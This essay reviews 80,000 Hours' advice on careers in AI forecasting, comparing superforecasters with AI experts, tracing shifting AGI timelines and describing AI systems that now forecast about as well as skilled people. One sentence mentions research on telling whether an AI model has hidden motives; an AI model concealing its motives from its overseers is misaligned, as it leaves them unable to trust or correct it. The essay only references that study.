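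Cotra studied computer science and ran a student course on effective altruism, then interned at GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. She said the work required no advanced mathematics. She found it hard to know when a report was finished, because a new field has no shared standard for how much is enough. She didn't remain a full-time forecaster either. Her 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours was about how to tell whether an AI model has hidden motives, and in 2024 she led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for technical AI safety.

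### Superforecasters against AI experts

In 2024, Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, discussed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80,000 Hours. He helped run the tournament, which directly compared general forecasters with specialists. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They forecast alone, then in teams with others from their own group, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they saw another team's reasoning. The organisers paid them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

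The typical superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the typical AI expert put it at 3%. Months of paid debate hardly narrowed the gap. Since nobody can settle the question by waiting for the answer, the tournament included shorter-term questions that would show who understood AI better.

The institute scored these in 2025. Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. Four questions were about progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, including when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% probability, and experts 24.6%. For a gold medal by 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

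Benjamin Todd found the same pattern in more recent forecasts. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), he scored 18 months of AI predictions. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Some of these misses were much larger than others. Superforecasters made a moderate error in expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

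### Does forecasting skill carry over to AI?

One reading of this record is that AI needs better forecasters. If even people with the best general records were badly wrong on a subject this important, someone who combined their habits with knowledge of AI could be very valuable. The experts' better results support this, as does the work of Hernandez, who thought a forecaster should learn enough about a field to ask its experts good questions.

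The other reading is that superforecasters' skill doesn't transfer to AI. They earned their reputation on questions where little usually changes, and Tetlock said in 2019 that predicting no change works well in the short term. That habit leads to bad forecasts in a field where compute has grown tenfold a year. On this view, they lack the necessary knowledge of AI, and a good tournament record is a poor reason to hire someone to forecast it.

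Some patterns of evidence may also lead people who update in small steps to make mistakes. In *Alex Lawsen on forecasting AI progress*, Lawsen, an 80,000 Hours adviser, described situations in which all the positive evidence points one way and the negative evidence is that nothing happens. In these situations, a forecaster should make a tiny change on every uneventful day. People who forget to do this tend to overreact when something finally happens, and watching too many quiet days may leave people unprepared for it.

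The second reading fits the results slightly better, because superforecasters matched the experts over all subjects but fell behind on AI. But the evidence is weaker than the number of questions suggests. Most of the misses happened because AI improved faster than people expected, so they are more like one large error than many separate ones. In such a period, anyone inclined to expect rapid progress will look skilful. People who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to work on it, which could explain the experts' lead even if their judgement was no better. Todd's own FrontierMath forecast also shows that following AI closely was not enough to predict its progress accurately.

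In a fairer test, superforecasters would study AI for several months, AI researchers would train in forecasting, and both groups would answer the same questions, including some where progress might be slower than expected and some where it might be faster. Until someone runs that test, readers with a strong general forecasting record have reason to think they can learn to forecast AI, but little evidence that they can do it already.

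## How AI timelines changed the advice in 2025 and 2026

80,000 Hours uses AI forecasts to decide whom it should try to help. In its decision-making profile, it reasons that most work on the risks of transformative AI is more useful before such AI exists. If such AI is coming soon, the best people to recruit are mid-career professionals, who already have experience, but students have time to train and enter the field if it is a few decades away.

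To choose between these groups, 80,000 Hours followed Cotra's forecasts, surveys of experts and Samotsvety's estimates. It couldn't tell which method was best, but thought there was a decent chance that younger people would have enough time to contribute. It probably wrote this before the November 2024 US election, since it uses the election as an example of an open question.

### The move to AI

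When 80,000 Hours announced a new strategy in 2025, it said companies could plausibly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Five years earlier, most of its staff would have predicted a much later date. 80,000 Hours also argued that few people were working on the risks of AI, and that there was still time to influence AI before governments and companies settled on laws and norms. It had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, so the main change was in how much of its own effort it spent on AI.

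From then on, 80,000 Hours would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, though it would keep its old pages online. Staff would choose new work by how much it helped AI go better, rather than by how closely it was related to AI. AI forecasting easily meets this standard, but general forecasting does so only to the extent that it helps people deal with AI. This may be why 80,000 Hours has changed its forecasting review so little.

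One commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AI work under a separate name, because newer projects could not soon replace a general careers service refined over thirteen years. The commenter added that if transformative AI was five years away, the world needed its experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not those experts believed the timelines. 80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website and might still build one, but that its existing site did not convey how urgent it thought AI was. It conceded that the narrower focus might lose some of its usual audience, which could even reduce its impact on AI.

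80,000 Hours called the strategy a bet and set a fairly high threshold for reversing it. It planned to work out which signs would show that the strategy was failing, but gave no specific ones in the announcement. Dafoe's rule about the game of Go was stricter, because he had chosen the sign in advance.

### Todd's case for AGI by 2030

Todd set out the evidence in April 2025 in *The Case for AGI by 2030*. Developers were using over four times as much computation each year to train their largest models, and better algorithms were making that computation about three times as effective each year. Effective compute, the measure Hernandez had used, was therefore growing roughly twelvefold a year. Companies were also training models to reason, letting them run longer before answering, and building agents that could carry out multi-step tasks.

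Small gains in reliability can make agents much more useful. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task only about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 82% of the time.

Todd expected these trends to last until 2028 and perhaps 2032, when money, electricity, chips and researchers would start to run short. For example, AI chips were on course to use about 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold expansion would take 40%. He expected that by then either AI would be speeding up AI research or progress would slow sharply. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew by only 50% a year, an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half.

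Todd gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds, though his estimate for the faster one varied between 30% and 80% "depending on the day". He also thought the chance of AGI arriving in any given year would peak around 2027 and might be ten times lower by the mid-2030s. A single expected date does not show this pattern. Someone who averages forecasts of 2029 and 2051 and plans for 2040 is preparing for a year in which he thought AGI was fairly unlikely to arrive.

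Todd thought the best argument against his view was that AI might remain bad at long, poorly defined tasks. If coding is half of an engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer's total output only about doubles. In a newsletter that June, 80,000 Hours (2025) said that there was a good chance AGI would not arrive by 2030 and that some people thought it was decades away.

### When a forecast changes a decision

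This invented example shows how much a timelines forecast can be worth to an organisation like 80,000 Hours. Suppose the organisation can fund only one of two programmes. A programme for students is worth 100 if AGI is more than ten years away, and a programme for mid-career professionals is worth 60 if AGI is more than two years away. Otherwise, each is worth nothing. The expected value of each programme is its worth multiplied by the chance that AGI is that far away.

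| Forecast | Chance AGI is over 10 years away | Chance AGI is over 2 years away | Student programme | Mid-career programme | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 95% | 70 | 57 | Students |
| Much shorter timelines | 40% | 90% | 40 | 54 | Mid-career |
| Slightly shorter timelines | 60% | 95% | 60 | 57 | Students |

The organisation should switch if a new forecast gives the much shorter timelines, and it gains 14 by switching. If the forecast gives the slightly shorter ones, the organisation should keep its original choice, so the forecast adds nothing, however accurate it is. When the chance that AGI is more than two years away is 95%, the organisation should switch only if the chance that it is more than ten years away falls below 57%.

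The organisation doesn't know the result when it pays for the forecast. If the forecast has a one in four chance of giving the much shorter timelines, and any other result wouldn't change the choice, it is worth 3.5 on average. But if the original figures were right and a bad forecast led the organisation to switch, the organisation would lose 13.

The example simplifies real decisions, since an organisation can run both programmes or change its mind halfway. It also assumes that people are equally useful whenever AGI arrives. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd said some people believe their work matters most if AGI comes soon, because the world will be least prepared. But someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be 10 or 100 times more able to help than a new graduate. Considering both arguments, he thought people should plan for timelines somewhat longer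 than the shortest plausible ones.

### Two reversals in about a year

Forecasts of AGI have been unstable. In January 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) reported that the Metaculus forecast for AGI had moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the previous year. AI companies had hoped that training models on maths and coding would also make them good at messier tasks, such as organising an event, but it mostly hadn't. The *AI 2027* team had also added one or two years to its timelines after correcting its model, which hadn't accounted for AI improvements getting harder to find.

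Wiblin said then that he would be shocked if companies fully automated AI research in 2027. He could imagine it happening in 2028, and thought 2029 or 2030 plausible. By July 2026 he had moved each date a year earlier, so he now thought 2028 plausible. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he said his AGI timelines had also shortened by about a year, and that the January episode might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published. Useful AI agents had arrived about a year earlier than he expected, and AI companies' revenue had grown much faster than he expected. He still saw a real chance that AGI would take until the mid-2030s.

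He also withdrew much of his argument that AI progress was likely to become unaffordable. In January he had said that over two-thirds of the gains from reasoning models came from letting them think for longer, which costs more each time someone uses them, and that some agents seemed to cost as much per hour as a human engineer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then analysed METR's tests and found that AI's costs had stayed at about 3% of the cost of a person doing the same task. The models were thinking for longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks, which would also take a person longer.

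Wiblin noted that this was one analysis of one benchmark. Still, within six months it had removed much of the support for a leading argument for longer timelines. Finding such a mistake before AGI arrives is a good example of what a skilled AI forecaster can contribute.

The swing on Metaculus would not have changed the choice in the invented example. Both dates were less than ten years away when forecasters gave them. If each date was the midpoint of the forecast, the chance of AGI taking more than ten years was below 50% both times. The mid-career programme would therefore have been better in both cases, provided the chance of AGI within two years was small. But a two-year change could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to start a five-year degree.

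### What nobody is measuring

The best-known measure of AI progress no longer works well for the strongest models. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete at least half the time. That length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since. Wiblin said that by July 2026 the best models could often do tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and that METR had no standard tasks hard enough to find their limit.

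These are also the tasks AI is best at, because a computer can check the answers. Wiblin most wanted to know whether AI is improving faster at clean tasks like these or at messy ones, such as running a business. He considered this one of the most important research questions for predicting when AI will transform society, and said researchers could not answer it with existing tests.

Two results give some evidence of how well AI does messy work now. The company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm, where it hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but sometimes failed to order the food. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. In a new test that simulates a month of office work, the best model met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. Neither result shows much about how fast AI is improving, and it isn't obvious how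 to compare progress in running a café with progress in writing code.

Wiblin identified four other uncertainties that divide people with short and long timelines:

- which skills AI needs before it can improve itself without human help;
- whether current models lack some crucial ability, such as original insight, that present training methods can't easily produce;
- how far training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks;
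- whether automated AI research would soon run short of computing power.

AI companies may have unpublished evidence on the third. Outsiders could investigate parts of the others, but METR, at least, is short of people. Todd said in May that METR had about 30 excellent projects and enough staff to do one or two in the next quarter. He gave this as a reason to donate, but it is also a reason for some people to apply. METR needs technical staff who could earn very high salaries at AI companies, so a good forecasting record on Metaculus would not be enough.

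### Where AI forecasting appears as a job

80,000 Hours now describes AI forecasting mainly as part of other careers. Its review *AI policy and strategy research* lists "forecasting and measurement" as one of four types of research, alongside developing policies, judging whether they are feasible and doing technical work that informs them. It gives the example of Epoch AI, whose work helps decision makers prepare. 80,000 Hours rates its investigation for this review as "in-depth", a higher grade than it gives the forecasting review.

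It warns that much AI governance research may prove useless, and that people may be unable to tell even afterwards whether a given study affected a policy. Forecasters have a slight advantage because they can at least find out whether their forecasts were right, even if they can't tell whether those forecasts improved a decision.

80,000 Hours treats scenario writing as part of a different career, macrostrategy research, which it reviewed in April 2026. *Macrostrategy research* defines the field as the study of broad questions about humanity's future, including how a period of very rapid AI progress might unfold. Its example of work on that question is the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. 80,000 Hours guesses that only dozens of people do macrostrategy research full-time with a focus on AI. It presents this as a reason to enter the field, but says that there are few jobs and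 that employers are very selective.

Forecasting skills are "not always essential" for this work. 80,000 Hours puts more weight on choosing good questions, writing well and tolerating work that rarely gives clear feedback. Someone who enjoys forecasting because events soon prove them right or wrong may therefore dislike this work.

In a note to the review, 80,000 Hours also cites a prediction that was influential but wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich predicted imminent worldwide famine. Several governments responded to such fears, and in many Indian states people had to be sterilised to obtain water, ration cards or medical care. The example shows that persuading leaders can do great harm if the forecast is bad, whereas most of the case for forecasting assumes that the main difficulty is getting them to listen.

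80,000 Hours sometimes sends people interested in AI to the general forecasting review. The page for Wiblin's July episode links to the review under "Get involved". An undated copy of the *Epoch AI* page on the 80,000 Hours job board shows two open roles and links to the same review. The review describes behavioural science and institutional reform, which is poor preparation for applying to Epoch AI.

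### AI systems as forecasters

80,000 Hours also proposes having AI make the forecasts. Qureshi (2025), in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, recommended that perhaps a few hundred more people help develop AI tools for judgement and cooperation, including forecasting systems. They could build the tools, design tests for them, collect data on past forecasting mistakes or help institutions use the results. Qureshi suggested that people who couldn't do this yet might prepare by becoming experts in forecasting.

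She raised the objection that companies will build such tools anyway, which she thought likely for financial trading but less so for subjects where accurate predictions earn little money. She also worried that making AI better at forecasting could make it better at planning, and so more dangerous. She thought the tools would probably do more good than harm, because most bad decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation rather than malice.

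AI forecasting has improved quickly since then. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute's chief executive had expected this to take roughly another year. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms.

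FRI acknowledged that the comparison was weakened by the age of the superforecasters' forecasts, which were made in 2024. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the result, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts little, although teamwork and updating are central to their method. It also suspected that some AI systems were largely copying market prices. In earlier FRI research, one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

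Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running new contests. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on 1 December that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had won by about 20 points. Four of the professionals in the summer 2026 contest still finished above every individual bot, but on these questions the best AI systems are now about as good as a team of very good forecasters.

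Some forecasters have changed their minds about how well AI can forecast. In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he said they were now close, and gave their success on important open problems in mathematics as one reason. He also disclosed that he had been working with an AI forecasting company.

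Conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, are harder than ordinary ones, and Alexander (2026) asked in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* whether AI's success would carry over to them. Leaders need such forecasts to compare policies. People who can write conditional questions, test the answers and explain them to officials may still have useful work, but answering ordinary forecasting questions looks like a poor plan for a long career.

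### Is there time for a PhD?

The older forecasting review expects researchers to have a PhD, which may now take too long. A student who starts a five-year PhD in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032. In the fastest of three scenarios that Todd described in May 2026, AGI arrives between about 2028 and 2030, before the student graduates. In the second, AI can do AI research by the early 2030s, so the student might finish just in time. In the third, progress stalls for perhaps several decades, so spending five years on a PhD does no harm.

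Todd's advice partly supports taking the risk. He thought younger people should generally focus on the second scenario because they can do little in the first, while established professionals could focus on the first. But when he estimated that experience might make someone 10 or 100 times more useful, he was talking about a senior position in government. A new psychology PhD doesn't bring that kind of influence, and by then AI may do much of the forecasting that the student has learned to improve.

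The careers in the newer reviews require less formal training. Macrostrategy organisations don't require a PhD, though universities do. Some jobs in AI policy research require an advanced degree, which 80,000 Hours considers useful but slow to get. It suggests that people test their fit by spending 10 or 20 hours on a macrostrategy question, or by publishing some policy analysis and asking for comments. It advises those who get no encouragement after a month or so to look for a mentor or a fellowship instead of continuing alone.

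Todd said some people had moved into AI safety within months. They took a short course, asked organisations what would make them strong candidates in three months, and produced something to show employers. He admitted that many of the jobs were very competitive. Still, someone who tries this and fails loses only a few months, so a newcomer to AI forecasting should usually try it before starting a PhD. A PhD makes more sense for someone who can study AI directly and publish useful results along the way.

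Whittlestone has a doctorate and worked on evidence-based policy before moving into AI policy, which she eventually led at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. She started when 80,000 Hours thought AGI was much further away.
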